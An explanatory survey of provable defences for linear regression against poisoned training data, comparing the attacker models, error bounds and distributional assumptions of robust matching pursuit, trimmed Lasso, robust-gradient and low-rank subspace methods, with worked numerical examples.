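# Certified linear regression against poisoned training data: what the early guarantees assumed, and how later work removed the assumptions

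## What does it mean to guarantee a regression against poisoned training data?

Linear regression predicts one number from several others. Each row of the training data pairs a feature vector x (say a patient's age, weight and genotype) with a response y (the dose of a drug that suits the patient). The fitted model predicts y as a weighted sum of the features, and the weights are called coefficients. The usual way to choose them is ordinary least squares, which minimizes the sum of the squared residuals. A residual is a row's response minus the model's prediction for that row.

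Poisoning means changing the training data in order to change the trained model. In *Manipulating Machine Learning*, Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018) poisoned a regression that predicts doses of the blood thinner Warfarin, and the predicted dose changed by an average of 93% for three in four patients. Most defences are heuristics, but a smaller group of methods comes with a proof that an attacker with a limited budget can do only limited harm. These proofs differ in what they bound, which attackers they allow, and what they assume about the clean data, meaning the data as they would be without the attack.

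### How one row can reverse a regression

In a linear model with a single feature and no intercept, the least-squares slope is the sum of x·y over the rows divided by the sum of x². Nine rows at x = 1, y = 1 give a slope of 9/9 = 1. If an attacker adds a tenth row at x = 10, y = −10, the slope becomes (9 − 100)/(9 + 100), or about −0.83, although nine of the ten rows lie on a line with slope 1.

An analyst cannot find the poisoned row by looking for the worst fit. Each clean row now misses the line by 1.83 and the poisoned row by only 1.65, so deleting the row with the largest residual would remove a clean one. Rousseeuw (1984), in *Least Median of Squares Regression*, found the same masking in simulated data, where the largest least-squares residuals belonged to good points.

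The tenth row influences the fit so much because its x value is far from zero. Statisticians measure this with leverage, which is how far a row's fitted value moves when its own response moves by one unit. In this example, a row's leverage equals its x² divided by the sum of x² over all rows. That is 100/109, or 0.92, for the poisoned row and less than 0.01 for each clean one. Leverages add up to the number of coefficients (here one), so those of the nine clean rows total only 0.08.

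A regression method's breakdown point is the smallest share of rows that someone must replace to move its estimate arbitrarily far. For ordinary least squares it is one row out of n, or 1/n, which tends to zero as the data set grows. The mean of a list of numbers has the same breakdown point. The median has a breakdown point of 50%, which is also the maximum for regression. Bhatia, Jain and Kar (2015) explain this limit in *Robust Regression via Hard Thresholding*. An attacker who controls half of the responses can choose a different set of coefficients and make that half fit them exactly as well as the other half fits the true ones, so nobody can tell which half is clean.

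Even a breakdown point of 50% is a weak guarantee, because it only keeps the error finite, and a finite error can be enormous. Rousseeuw treated a good breakdown point as nearly necessary for a good method, but not sufficient.

Classical robust statistics produced several replacements for least squares, mostly to handle accidental outliers. Huber's loss squares small residuals but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. Least trimmed squares drops the rows with the largest residuals and minimises the sum of squares over the rest. On the ten rows above, Huber's loss with a cut-off of 1.5 gives a slope of about −0.87, slightly worse than least squares, while least trimmed squares returns exactly 1. Rousseeuw ran a larger test with 30 good points around a line of slope 1 and a cluster of 20 bad ones. Least squares gave a slope of −0.47 and Huber's method nearly the same, whereas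 minimising the median squared residual gave 0.97. But an attacker can make bad rows much harder to spot than accidental errors. Jagielski and colleagues built one attack by sampling from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as the training data, then setting the responses to do the most damage.

### What the attacker may change

Papers on the subject grant the attacker different powers, and their budgets do not translate one to one.

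An insertion-only attacker adds rows without changing the clean ones. Jagielski and colleagues use this model, with p poisoned rows added to n clean ones, and state the budget as the ratio α = p/n. The corruption fraction, the attacker's share of the rows the defender receives, is then α/(1 + α), so a ratio of 0.25 means that 20% of the received rows are poisoned. Jagielski and colleagues also require the inserted values to stay within a fixed range, typically that of the training data, which would forbid the row at x = 10 above. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, describe an older, random version known as Huber's contamination model. Each row comes from the clean distribution with probability 1 − ε and from the attacker's distribution with probability ε, and the attacker chooses that distribution without seeing the clean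 rows.

A deletion-only attacker can remove rows but not add any. Even so, a few deletions can be enough to remove every row that carries information about some coefficient. In *Reducing Certified Regression to Certified Classification for General Poisoning Attacks*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) mainly consider an attacker who can insert and delete rows in any mixture, up to a limit on the total, but they evaluate their methods against the weaker deletion-only attacker.

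In the replacement model, which Diakonikolas and Kane call strong contamination, the attacker inspects all n rows and then replaces up to εn of them with arbitrary values. *Efficient Algorithms for Outlier-Robust Regression* (Klivans, Kothari and Meka, 2018) proves its results against this attacker. Hammoudeh and Lowd would count each replacement as two changes, a deletion and an insertion, so a budget of ten replacements corresponds to twenty of their changes.

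Finally, some attackers can corrupt only the responses. In the model of Bhatia and colleagues, the attacker sees the features, the true coefficients and the noise before deciding which responses to change and by how much. Klivans and colleagues point out that "robust regression" often refers to this setting alone, so it helps to check whether a paper that uses the term also allows attacks on the features.

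### Why corrupted features are harder than corrupted responses

The ten-row example shows this difference if the analyst minimises the sum of absolute residuals instead of squared residuals. When the attacker must keep x = 1 and can choose only the response, the slope stays at 1 however extreme the response is, because the nine clean rows outweigh the poisoned one. If the attacker can also set x = 10, the poisoned row counts ten times as much as a clean one, so it outweighs the other nine and moves the slope to −1. A method can therefore be immune to bad responses and still have a breakdown point of zero.

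Chen, Caramanis and Mannor (2013), in *Robust High Dimensional Sparse Regression and Matching Pursuit*, studied regressions with very many features, where the main task is to find the few that matter. Convex optimisation methods, including Huber's loss with a penalty on large coefficients, do this well when a constant fraction of the responses is corrupt. But Chen and colleagues proved that one poisoned row is enough to make a broad class of these methods fail if the attacker also controls the features.

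In the proof, the attacker picks a decoy, a coefficient vector with the same values as the true one but assigned to irrelevant features. The poisoned row has huge values on the decoy's features, zeros on the relevant features, and a response that the decoy fits exactly. So the decoy has zero residual on the poisoned row and some fixed loss on the clean rows. Any coefficient vector that uses only the relevant features predicts zero for the poisoned row, and the attacker can make its error there as large as they like. Once the loss from that error exceeds the decoy's total loss on the clean rows, no optimal solution has the right set of features.

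A defender could stop this particular attack by discarding rows with very large entries, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, but they also show that subtler attacks survive this defence. When the data have many features, poisoned rows may not look unusual individually, a difficulty that Diakonikolas and Kane treat as central to the field. In 10,000 dimensions, a typical draw from a standard Gaussian lies about 100 units from the mean. An attacker can place 1% of the rows at that distance, all in one direction, and move the average by one unit, even though no poisoned row is further out than a typical clean one.

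The guarantees differ depending on whether the attacker can corrupt the features. Given enough data with uncorrupted Gaussian features, Bhatia and colleagues recover the coefficients to any desired accuracy if the attacker controls less than 1/65 of the responses and there is no other noise. By their account, the earlier method of Chen and colleagues, which tolerates corrupted features, leaves an error that grows with the corruption fraction times √k, where k is the number of features that matter. Collecting more data does not eliminate that error.

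### Four things a guarantee may bound

The most direct target is the coefficient error, the distance between the estimated and true coefficients. This target suits a scientist who wants to know which genes affect a disease. It assumes that true coefficients exist, meaning that the clean data follow a linear rule plus noise.

Klivans and colleagues instead bound their fitted function's expected squared error on new data from the clean distribution, comparing it with that of the best linear function for the same distribution. The true relationship need not be linear. A low error does not determine the coefficients. If two features are almost always equal, a model that puts all the weight on the first predicts nearly as well as one that puts it all on the second, yet the two coefficient vectors are far apart.

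Jagielski and colleagues bound the loss of the best possible trimmed fit on some subset containing a share 1 − α of the clean training rows. With α = 0.2 and no penalty on the coefficients, the mean squared error on that subset is at most 1.25 times what least squares would have achieved on the full clean data. The theorem does not bound the error on the remaining fifth of the clean rows, and the algorithm they actually run may not find the best fit.

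All of these guarantees can hold while one particular prediction is badly wrong. For example, the mean squared error over 1,000 patients can be 0.01 when 999 predictions are perfect and the last is off by more than 3 units. A pointwise guarantee treats each prediction separately. Hammoudeh and Lowd let the user set a lower and an upper limit for the prediction, and they compute a certified robustness R, a number of row insertions or deletions that cannot push the prediction outside those limits. They get this guarantee by using a median to make the prediction. A prediction with a large R can still be inaccurate, because R measures only how stable the prediction is when the training data changes.

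### Recovery guarantees and certificates

The guarantees also differ in kind. A recovery guarantee is a theorem that if the clean data come from a certain type of distribution, then with high probability a procedure's error in estimating the coefficients stays below a bound, whatever the attacker does within the budget. The theorem of Klivans and colleagues has the same form, but bounds the loss instead of the coefficient error. Such a theorem can be stated without a data set, but the user has to believe its assumption about the clean data, which is hard to check when the attacker may have changed some of the only rows available. Hammoudeh and Lowd object that the guarantee is void if the assumption is false.

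By contrast, the defender computes a certificate from the actual data set, and it holds for every attack within the stated budget, with no condition on where the data came from. In the earlier example, the nine clean rows give a prediction of 2 at x = 2. If that prediction must stay between 1 and 3, least squares has R = 8 against an attacker who can only delete rows, because any single surviving row still gives a slope of 1. If the attacker can insert arbitrary rows, R = 0.

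Certificates remain useful when the poisoning has already happened. If the received rows differ from the clean ones by at most R insertions and deletions, the certificate also covers the clean data set, so a model trained on the clean data would also have made a prediction within the limits.

The theorem of Jagielski and colleagues resembles a certificate because it needs no assumption about the data distribution. However, the bound as they state it contains the loss of the model fit to clean data, which the defender cannot observe.

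### The usual assumptions

A recovery guarantee needs assumptions, even with unlimited computing time. Suppose that 99% of the clean rows have x = 0 and y = 0, while the other 1% have x = 1 and a response equal to the true slope. Only the rows with x = 1 give any information about the slope, and an attacker who may replace 1% of the data can replace them all with rows that fit a different slope. Klivans and colleagues make the same point for regression in general, and Diakonikolas and Kane make it for the simpler problem of estimating a mean.

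Some assumptions are architectural, which means that they restrict the model being fitted, usually to a linear one. The others are distributional and concern how the clean data arise. Four terms come up again and again:

- Sparse coefficients: only k of the p coefficients differ from zero. If a disease risk depends on 10 genes out of 20,000, then k is 10.
- Low-rank features: the feature vectors lie in, or close to, a subspace with far fewer dimensions than there are features. A table that lists everyone's height in centimetres, inches and feet has three features but one dimension.
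- Sub-Gaussian: the tails of the distribution are no heavier than those of some Gaussian. Anything with fixed limits qualifies, such as the roll of a die, but incomes usually do not.
- Hypercontractivity: in every direction, the higher moments of the features are at most a constant times the matching power of the second moment. For the fourth moment of a single feature, this means that the average of x⁴ is at most a constant times the square of the average of x². The constant is 3 for a Gaussian with mean zero and 1 for a coin flip scored as +1 or −1. For the feature in the 99-to-1 example it is 100, because so few rows carry all of the variation.

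## What did the guarantees for sparse regression assume?

A search for the genes behind a disease may involve 20,000 features and only a few hundred rows. Ordinary least squares cannot identify the right coefficients, because infinitely many coefficient vectors fit the data exactly. Statisticians therefore assume that the coefficients are sparse, meaning that only k of the p features matter, and try to find those k. The best-known method, the Lasso, minimises the squared error plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. If the data is unpoisoned and the features are well behaved, the Lasso succeeds with a number of rows of order k·log p, and no method can succeed with a smaller order. For k = 10 and p = 20,000, k·log p is about 100.

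Chen and colleagues studied a poisoned version of the problem in which n clean rows follow a linear model, y = ⟨x, β*⟩ + e. β* is the vector of true coefficients, ⟨x, β*⟩ is the sum of the features weighted by those coefficients, and e is noise. The attacker sees the clean rows and adds n₁ more, with any features and responses. The attacker's budget is n₁/n, the ratio of poisoned to clean rows.

The defender has to recover the support, which is the set of features with non-zero true coefficients, and estimate those coefficients. Recovering the support is demanding because a method that finds nine of ten relevant genes and replaces the tenth with an irrelevant one has failed, even though it may still predict fairly well.

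### Why convex methods and exhaustive search fail

In the decoy attack, one huge poisoned row makes irrelevant features fit better than relevant ones. The attack works against any method that minimises a convex loss of the residuals subject to a convex limit on the coefficients. Chen and colleagues assume only three mild conditions. The loss must grow without bound as the residuals grow, it must not increase when some residuals become zero, and the limit on the coefficients must apply equally to all features. The last condition ensures that any limit loose enough for the true coefficients also allows the decoy.

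The proof holds no matter how the clean data are generated. A method of this form would fail even with perfectly Gaussian features and tiny noise, so a defender who wants to recover the support needs a different kind of method.

One obvious method is exhaustive search, which tries every set of n rows with every set of k features and keeps the combination with the smallest squared error. Chen and colleagues proved that this method is surprisingly weak despite taking exponential time, even when the clean features are independent Gaussians.

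Suppose each clean feature has variance 1, the k relevant coefficients all equal 1, and the noise has variance k, the same as the signal. In every poisoned row, the attacker sets the relevant features to zero and gives one irrelevant feature the same huge value as the response. A model that swaps one relevant feature for this irrelevant one fits all the poisoned rows exactly.

The swap raises the expected squared error on each clean row from k to k + 2, because the model now has a wrong feature in place of a right one. But the search only has to fit n rows, so for each poisoned row it keeps, it can discard a clean one. The total error with the swap is about (n − n₁)(k + 2), compared with nk for the right features with all the poisoned rows discarded. The swap gives the lower total once n₁/n exceeds 2/(k + 2), which is 17% for k = 10 but only 2% for k = 100. After allowing for random fluctuations,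 Chen and colleagues conclude that the search fails at a ratio of about 3/(k + 1). Their proof also requires n to be at least of order k³·log p, a condition they believe is unnecessary.

This weakness depends on the noise. If the noise variance were v instead of k, the same calculation would give a threshold of 2/(v + 2). With no noise, this attack would need as many poisoned rows as clean ones.

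### The trimmed inner product

Matching pursuit is a fast way to look for relevant features. For each feature, it multiplies the feature's value by the response in every row and adds up the products. This sum is the inner product of the two columns. A large value suggests that the feature matters, but one poisoned row with a huge product can make the sum misleading.

Chen and colleagues replaced the sum with a trimmed inner product, which drops the n₁ products with the largest absolute values and adds up the rest. For the nine clean rows at x = 1, y = 1 and the poisoned row at x = 10, y = −10, the products are nine 1s and one −100, so the ordinary sum is −91. Dropping the −100 leaves a sum of 9. The average over the nine remaining rows is then 1, which equals the true slope.

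Their algorithm, robust matching pursuit, has three steps:

1. Compute the trimmed inner product of each of the p features with the response.
2. Select the k features for which it is largest in absolute value.
3. Use the trimmed inner products of those features as their coefficients, and set all other coefficients to zero.

Ordinary matching pursuit selects one feature at a time and recomputes the residuals after each choice. The robust version selects all the features in one pass, which Chen and colleagues chose because it simplifies the analysis. The user has to supply k and n₁, but overestimates are safe. If k is too high, the method returns extra features along with the right ones, and if n₁ is too high, the error bound is looser than necessary.

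The method only compares products of two numbers, so it doesn't require a test of whether a whole row of 4,000 features looks suspicious. For the same reason, the guarantee also covers an attacker who may alter up to n₁/2 entries in each feature column and in the response column. Such an attacker can alter every row, which would leave no data for a defence that discards bad rows. Chen and colleagues give the example of genetic experiments that each misread a few genes, although no gene is misread very often.

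Against either attacker, robust matching pursuit recovers the support with high probability if n₁ is at most of order n/(√k·log p), there are enough clean rows, and the relevant coefficients are not too small.

### What the proof uses

The proof writes the trimmed inner product for one feature as the sum of the products over all clean rows, minus the clean products that the method trimmed, plus the poisoned products that it kept.

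If ten poisoned products survive trimming, the method must have trimmed ten clean products that were at least as large, so the largest products in the clean data limit the damage. The proof needs sub-Gaussian tails to bound these clean products. With such tails, the largest clean feature value and the largest clean response are each at most about √(log p) times their typical size, so no clean product exceeds its typical size by more than a factor of order log p. If the clean data had heavier tails, the attacker could hide larger products among the clean ones.

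The total damage to one coefficient is therefore of order (n₁/n)·log p times the typical size of a response. If the k relevant coefficients are equal and the noise is no larger than the signal, a typical response is about √k times as large as one coefficient. Relevant features stay ahead of irrelevant ones only if the damage is smaller than a coefficient, which gives the limit of n/(√k·log p) on n₁. A relevant feature with an unusually small coefficient is easier for the attacker to hide, because the proof compares the damage with the smallest relevant coefficient.

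Chen and colleagues say that their method outperforms exhaustive search, since √k grows more slowly than k. But the log p factor matters at realistic sizes. Ignoring constants, √k·log p is smaller than k only when k exceeds (log p)², which is about 69 for p = 4,000. The comparison also assumes as much noise as signal. With little noise, exhaustive search would tolerate more poisoning, but it takes too much computation to be practical.

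The rest of the proof concerns only the clean rows. In a clean row, the product of feature j and the response is the sum of two terms. The first is the squared feature times its coefficient, which averages to β*ⱼ if the feature has variance 1. The second is the feature times the rest of the response, which consists of the other features' contributions and the noise. This second term averages to about zero if the features are independent with mean zero. The proof needs independence for this step, which involves no poisoned rows, so the method can fail when features are dependent even if there is no attack.

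Take three features with variance 1 and true coefficients (1, 1, 0), so that y = x₁ + x₂. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent, and let x₃ have a correlation of 0.6 with each of them. The expected products with y are:

- for x₁, 1 + 0 = 1
- for x₂, 0 + 1 = 1
- for x₃, 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2

The irrelevant feature, x₃, ranks first. With k = 2, the method chooses x₃ and one of the other two features, and returns coefficients such as (1, 0, 1.2). This vector is 1.56 away from the truth, further than the zero vector, which is 1.41 away. More data would not help, because these are the expected values.

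When more features are relevant, a weaker correlation is enough for an irrelevant feature to outrank them. Suppose that k independent features each have a coefficient of 1, and an irrelevant feature has correlation ρ with each. Its expected product with y is kρ, which exceeds that of the relevant features whenever ρ is greater than 1/k. For k = 10, ρ only has to exceed 0.1. The method failed in a later experiment on correlated features.

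### Allowing correlated features with a trimmed Lasso

A method can avoid this mistake by also accounting for the products between features. The conference version, *Robust Sparse Regression under Adversarial Corruption* (Chen, Caramanis and Mannor, 2013), puts the trimmed inner product into the Lasso and a related method, the Dantzig selector. The ordinary Lasso uses the data only through the inner products of features with the response and with one another, so trimmed inner products can replace all of them. The theorem about convex methods does not apply to the trimmed Lasso, because it no longer minimises a loss of the residuals.

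Liu, Lin and Yang (2015) extended this approach in *Robust Elastic Net Regression* and stated a bound for the trimmed Lasso that allows correlated features. Without the independence assumption, the tolerated ratio of poisoned to clean rows falls by a factor of √k, from order 1/(√k·log p) to order 1/(k·log p). This happens because errors in the products between features, which the simpler method assumes to be zero, add up over the k relevant coefficients.

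The bound also gets worse as the features become more correlated. It depends on the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, which is the variance of the features in the direction in which they vary least. In the three-feature example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0.15, compared with 1 for independent features, and the largest is 1.85. For Gaussian features with these correlations, the tolerated ratio is about a twelfth of its value for independent features.

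Trimming can also make the optimisation problem non-convex, because the trimmed matrix of products can have negative eigenvalues, which a covariance matrix never has. Liu, Lin and Yang proved that a simple gradient method still gets close enough to the best solution for the error bound to hold.

### Is the variance really "vanishing"?

In 2017, Liu, Li and colleagues criticised the 2013 guarantee in *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* for assuming independent sub-Gaussian features with "vanishing variance", of order 1/n. They considered this assumption a severe limit on the guarantee's scope.

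The criticism is right about independence and sub-Gaussian tails, but wrong about the variance. Chen and colleagues give each feature a variance of 1/n, but they also give the noise a variance of σ²/n, and they say the factor is only for normalisation. Multiplying both sides of y = ⟨x, β*⟩ + e by √n gives features with variance 1 and noise with variance σ², and leaves the coefficients unchanged. With 1,600 clean rows and σ = 2, this multiplies the standard deviations by 40, from 0.025 to 1 for the features and from 0.05 to 2 for the noise. Rescaling also preserves the ranking of the products, so the algorithm trims the same rows and selects the same features.

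The noise is not small relative to the signal either. In the theorem about exhaustive search, the two have equal variance.

The features must all have the same variance. If one feature has four times the variance of the others, its expected product with the response is four times its coefficient. An analyst would have to rescale the features first, using estimates of their variances that the attacker cannot distort.

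### The 2013 experiment

Chen and colleagues tested robust matching pursuit on simulated data with 1,600 clean rows and 4,000 features. Ten of the features were relevant, with coefficients of +1 or −1. The clean features were independent Gaussians, and the noise had a standard deviation of 2 when the features are scaled to variance 1.

Their attack was subtler than a single row of huge values. They found the combination of irrelevant features that best predicted the clean responses, and used it as a decoy. In each poisoned row, they placed the relevant features only three standard deviations from zero and set the response to what the true coefficients would predict with their signs reversed. They then scaled the irrelevant features so that the decoy predicted that response exactly.

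Chen and colleagues compared robust matching pursuit with the Lasso and with Justice Pursuit, a version of the Lasso that tolerates corrupted responses. They also tried Justice Pursuit after shrinking the largest feature values, and after discarding the rows that contained the most large values. They tuned the Lasso and Justice Pursuit to minimize coefficient error, which an analyst could not do without knowing the true coefficients. Robust matching pursuit still found more of the relevant features and had a lower error, especially with many poisoned rows. Beyond about 4% poisoning, the other methods returned coefficients close to zero, and the two preprocessing steps did not help much.

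The experiment supports the claim that cleaning up large values is not enough. It provides little evidence of how the method performs on real data, because the simulated features satisfied the independence assumption exactly.

### Repeating the step with robust gradients

All of these guarantees tolerate less poisoning as k, the number of relevant features, grows. *High Dimensional Robust Sparse Regression* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2018) proved that an efficient algorithm can withstand a constant corruption fraction ε for any k, even if the attacker can replace rows as well as add them. But it requires the clean data's features and noise to be Gaussian, which is a stronger assumption than sub-Gaussian.

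The method builds on iterative hard thresholding, an existing algorithm for sparse regression. The algorithm starts with all coefficients at zero. It then repeatedly moves them in the direction that reduces the squared error and sets all but the largest k′ of them to zero, where k′ is a multiple of k. To find the direction, it averages the gradients of all the rows. Each row's gradient is its feature vector times the difference between prediction and response.

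When all the coefficients are zero, the prediction is zero, so each row's gradient is minus the product of its features and its response. Robust matching pursuit is therefore a single step of this algorithm, with trimmed sums instead of averages. Liu, Shen and colleagues take many steps and use a better robust average.

Taking many steps helps with correlated features. On clean data, the average gradient is the covariance matrix times the difference between the current and true coefficients, so it is zero at the true coefficients no matter how the features are correlated. In the three-feature example, if the algorithm has unlimited clean data and keeps all three features, the first step still gives x₃ the largest coefficient, 0.65 compared with 0.54 for each of the others. After 50 steps, the coefficient of x₃ is 0.01 and the other two are 0.99.

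Repeating the step also shrinks the final error. In the one-step method, the products are as large as the responses, so the attacker can cause an error proportional to the size of the true coefficients, even without noise. With repeated steps, the predictions improve and the clean gradients shrink until only the noise is left. Liu, Shen and colleagues proved that the errors of the individual steps do not build up, so the final error has the same order as the noise-related error of a single robust average. Without noise, the method recovers the coefficients exactly, even though a constant fraction of the rows is corrupt.

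### How the robust average works

Trimming each feature separately lets an attacker push every relevant coefficient a little in the wrong direction. Over k coefficients, these small errors combine into an error √k times as large. The algorithm has to look at several features together to catch this, because poisoned gradients that all point the same way increase the variance in that direction even if no individual value looks unusual. It searches for directions that involve few features and have too much variance, then reduces the influence of the rows responsible.

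This works better the more precisely the defender knows the clean variance. Suppose the clean values in some direction have variance 1, and the attacker places a fraction ε of the rows at distance d. This shifts the average by about εd and raises the variance by about εd². If the defender knows only that the clean variance is at most some constant, the attacker can choose d of about 1/√ε and shift the average by about √ε. If the defender can detect an increase of order ε, the attacker must keep d below a constant to avoid detection, so the shift is only of order ε. For ε = 1%, the two shifts are about 0.1 and 0.01.

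The Gaussian assumption provides this knowledge. If the features are Gaussian with identity covariance, meaning they are independent with variance 1, an exact formula gives the covariance of the gradients in terms of their mean and the noise level. Liu, Shen and colleagues use this formula in an algorithm that repeatedly adjusts the weights of the rows until no direction has much more variance than the formula predicts.

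When the covariance of the features is unknown, the formula can't be used. A filter that needs only an upper limit on the variance replaces it. As long as the variance in some direction exceeds the limit, the filter deletes rows at random, one at a time, favouring those that lie far out in that direction. Each deletion removes a poisoned row with probability at least 3/4, and with high probability the filter stops after deleting at most 1.5εn rows. But setting the limit requires the noise level and the size of the true gradient, which the theorem assumes are known.

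The table shows the guarantees without constants and some logarithmic factors. The numbers of data rows are for one step of the algorithm, because the proof uses a fresh batch of data at each step. Liu, Shen and colleagues think this requirement is an artefact of the proof, and did not follow it in their experiments.

| Covariance of the clean Gaussian features | Robust average | Coefficient error | Rows per step |
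|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Reweighting | σε | k²·log p / ε² |
| Identity | Filter | σ√ε | k²·log p / ε |
| Unknown, at most r non-zero entries in each row and column | Filter | σ√ε | r²k²·log p / ε |

The error of order σε is close to the best any method could achieve. The reweighting algorithm adapts one that Balakrishnan, Du, Li and Singh published in 2017. Liu, Shen and colleagues found a counterexample to a lemma in the original analysis but proved the performance claim another way.

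Assuming a sparse covariance matrix reduces the number of rows needed, because the robust average needs few rows only if the true gradient has few non-zero entries. If each feature is correlated with only a few others, the gradient can be non-zero only for features whose coefficients are still wrong and the features correlated with them. But if one common factor moves all the features, as the overall market does with share prices, then r = p and the advantage disappears. Later sparse methods addressed general covariance matrices.

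The constants can also be large. When features are correlated, the theorem sets k′, the number of coefficients kept at each step, to k times the square of the ratio between the largest and smallest eigenvalues of the covariance matrix. With the eigenvalues of the three-feature example, this ratio is about 12, so the algorithm would keep around 300 features to find two. The theorem bounds the coefficient error but, unlike the result of Chen and colleagues, does not guarantee recovery of the exact support when there is noise.

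### The price in rows

Without poisoning, sparse regression needs on the order of k·log p rows, but every guarantee in the table requires k² in place of k. In the gene example with k = 10, p = 20,000 and ε = 0.1, the reweighting formula gives about 99,000 rows, ignoring constants, compared with 100 for clean data. The filter's formula gives about 9,900 rows for independent features and 89,000 when r = 3. These guarantees need fewer rows than features only when p is very large compared with k² and 1/ε. Someone who can accept an error larger than σε needs fewer rows.

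Fast algorithms seem to need the extra factor of k. Exponential-time methods achieve nearly the same error with order k·log p rows, so that many rows contain enough information. Liu, Shen and colleagues point to a lower bound for algorithms that access the data only through estimated averages, which suggests that these algorithms cannot avoid the k². This is evidence against a fast algorithm that needs fewer rows, but it does not rule out one that uses the data in another way.

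### The tests of robust gradients

Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the filter in simulations, beginning with the robust average alone. They used corruption fractions of 10%, 15% and 20% and averaged the results over 15 trials. The poisoned gradients had the same length as the true average gradient but were perpendicular to it, so that simple pruning would not remove them. When the number of rows grew in proportion to k²·log p / ε, the squared error relative to ε stayed nearly constant as k and p changed, as the theory predicts. These tests were small, with 50 features when k varied and k = 5 when the number of features varied.

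The experiment on the full regression used 500 features, of which five were relevant, with coefficients of +1 or −1. The poisoned rows had random features of +1 or −1, and their responses were the negative of the true prediction. The error fell by a roughly constant factor at each step and then levelled off. With 10% corruption and no noise, it fell to the limit of numerical precision. This agrees with the theorem on exact recovery, but the attack was fixed, and an attacker who designed the poisoned rows around the filter might do more damage.

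They then repeated the regression with correlated features and found nearly the same performance, but the correlations were mild. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.37, features two places apart had a correlation of 0.02, and the rest were practically uncorrelated.

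## What did the guarantee for low-rank data assume?

Robust matching pursuit requires independent features, but the features in many real datasets are far from independent. A log of web traffic may record connections, bytes sent and bytes received, which rise and fall together. In *Robust Linear Regression Against Training Data Poisoning* (2017), Liu and colleagues aim to exploit this dependence. They assume that the clean features are low-rank, lying in a k-dimensional subspace, but not that they are independent or sub-Gaussian.

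The guarantee still makes some older assumptions. The clean responses are a linear function of the features plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. The features may contain small measurement errors. The attacker knows the clean data and the algorithm, and adds n₁ rows to the n clean ones. The attacker's budget is the ratio of poisoned to clean rows, γ = n₁/n. The defender must know k and either n or a lower bound on n.

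The method builds on principal component regression, which has two stages. The first finds the subspace and describes each row by its k coordinates there. The second regresses the response on those coordinates, so a table with 400 features and k = 10 needs only ten coefficients. An attacker can interfere with either stage. Rows outside the subspace may lead the defender to the wrong subspace, and rows inside it with false responses may distort the regression.

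Liu and colleagues bound the error of the predictions, because low-rank data do not determine the coefficients.

### Finding the subspace when features are exact

When the features contain no measurement error, the algorithm searches for n rows that fit into a k-dimensional subspace and returns that subspace. At most n₁ of the chosen rows are poisoned, so at least n − n₁ are clean. If these clean rows span all k dimensions, the subspace must be the correct one.

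Let MS be the largest number of clean rows that lie in a subspace of k − 1 dimensions. Liu and colleagues proved that their algorithm always finds the right subspace if n₁ + MS < n. If n₁ + MS ≥ n, some attack limits every algorithm to a success probability of at most one half.

In that attack, the attacker takes the smaller subspace that contains MS clean rows and adds a direction perpendicular to all the clean data. The attacker then draws the poisoned rows from the resulting k-dimensional subspace. The defender now has two explanations for the data that both fit the attacker's budget. Either the new rows are poisoned, or they are genuine and the n − MS clean rows outside the smaller subspace are poisoned.

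For example, suppose the features measure symptoms of a rare disease that only 10 of 100 patients have. The other 90 patients' rows contain only zeros. If the ten non-zero rows all lie on one line through the origin, then k = 1. A subspace of zero dimensions contains only the origin, so MS = 90. If the attacker adds nine rows on a different line through the origin, the defender can find 100 rows on the right line (90 zeros and 10 others) but only 99 on the wrong one. With a tenth poisoned row, both lines contain 100 rows, and no method can tell which is right.

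Liu and colleagues also derive a general upper limit on γ. Any k − 1 rows fit into k − 1 dimensions, so MS is at least k − 1, and recovery is impossible once γ reaches 1 − (k − 1)/n. In the example, this limit rules out recovery only when 100 or more rows are poisoned, which is ten times as many as the attacker needs.

The quantity n − MS is the smallest number of clean rows whose deletion lowers the rank of the data. If a feature is non-zero in only 20 of 10,000 rows, deleting those 20 rows is enough, so 20 poisoned rows can defeat every method. Tables with a column for each medical diagnosis or postcode often have such features. If the clean rows are instead Gaussian within the subspace, no k of them fit into k − 1 dimensions. Then MS = k − 1, and the defender can tolerate almost as many poisoned rows as clean ones. Both kinds of data are low-rank, so the guarantee depends on how the rows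 are spread within the subspace.

### How evenly the clean rows must spread

The earlier paper *Robust PCA via Outlier Pursuit* (Xu, Caramanis and Sanghavi, 2010) explicitly included this requirement, that enough clean rows represent each direction of the subspace. It measured this with a parameter μ, the largest leverage of any clean row divided by the average leverage, k/n. In the disease example, if the ten non-zero rows are equal, each has a leverage of 1/10 and the average is 1/100, so μ = 10.

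A cap on leverage also limits the attack on the subspace. Removing a direction from the data requires deleting rows whose leverages add up to at least 1, which takes at least n/(μk) rows. Liu and colleagues' condition therefore holds whenever n₁ is below n/(μk). In the example, n/(μk) is 100/10 = 10 rows, which equals the true threshold.

Outlier Pursuit, the method of Xu and colleagues, splits the data table into a low-rank part and a part in which only a few rows are non-zero. Xu and colleagues point out that, without further assumptions, no method can cope once the attacker controls 1/(k + 1) of the received rows. For example, if n clean rows are split equally among k perpendicular directions, each direction rests on n/k rows, and n/k poisoned rows can imitate it. Outlier Pursuit runs in polynomial time, but its guarantee covers only about 7% of that limit, a ratio of poisoned to clean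 rows of 9/(121μk).

Maunu and Lerman (2019), in *Robust Subspace Recovery with Adversarial Outliers*, require the clean rows to "permeate" the subspace instead of concentrating on a smaller one. When the clean rows are well spread, they find that exact recovery is possible in principle with a constant ratio of clean to poisoned rows. But they expect a polynomial-time algorithm to need on the order of k clean rows for every poisoned one in the worst case.

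This matters because the algorithm in Liu and colleagues' theorem is impractical, since there are about 10¹¹⁹ ways to choose 210 rows out of 400. In their experiments, they instead used a fast alternating procedure, which can stop at a local optimum.

Other researchers obtained fast algorithms by restricting the attacker. *Algorithms and Hardness for Robust Subspace Recovery* (Hardt and Moitra, 2012) requires only slightly more than a share k/m of the rows to be clean, where m is the number of features. For k = 10 and m = 400, that is 2.5%. However, the poisoned rows must be in general position, meaning they have no linear structure of their own. An attacker can break this condition by placing all the poisoned rows on one line.

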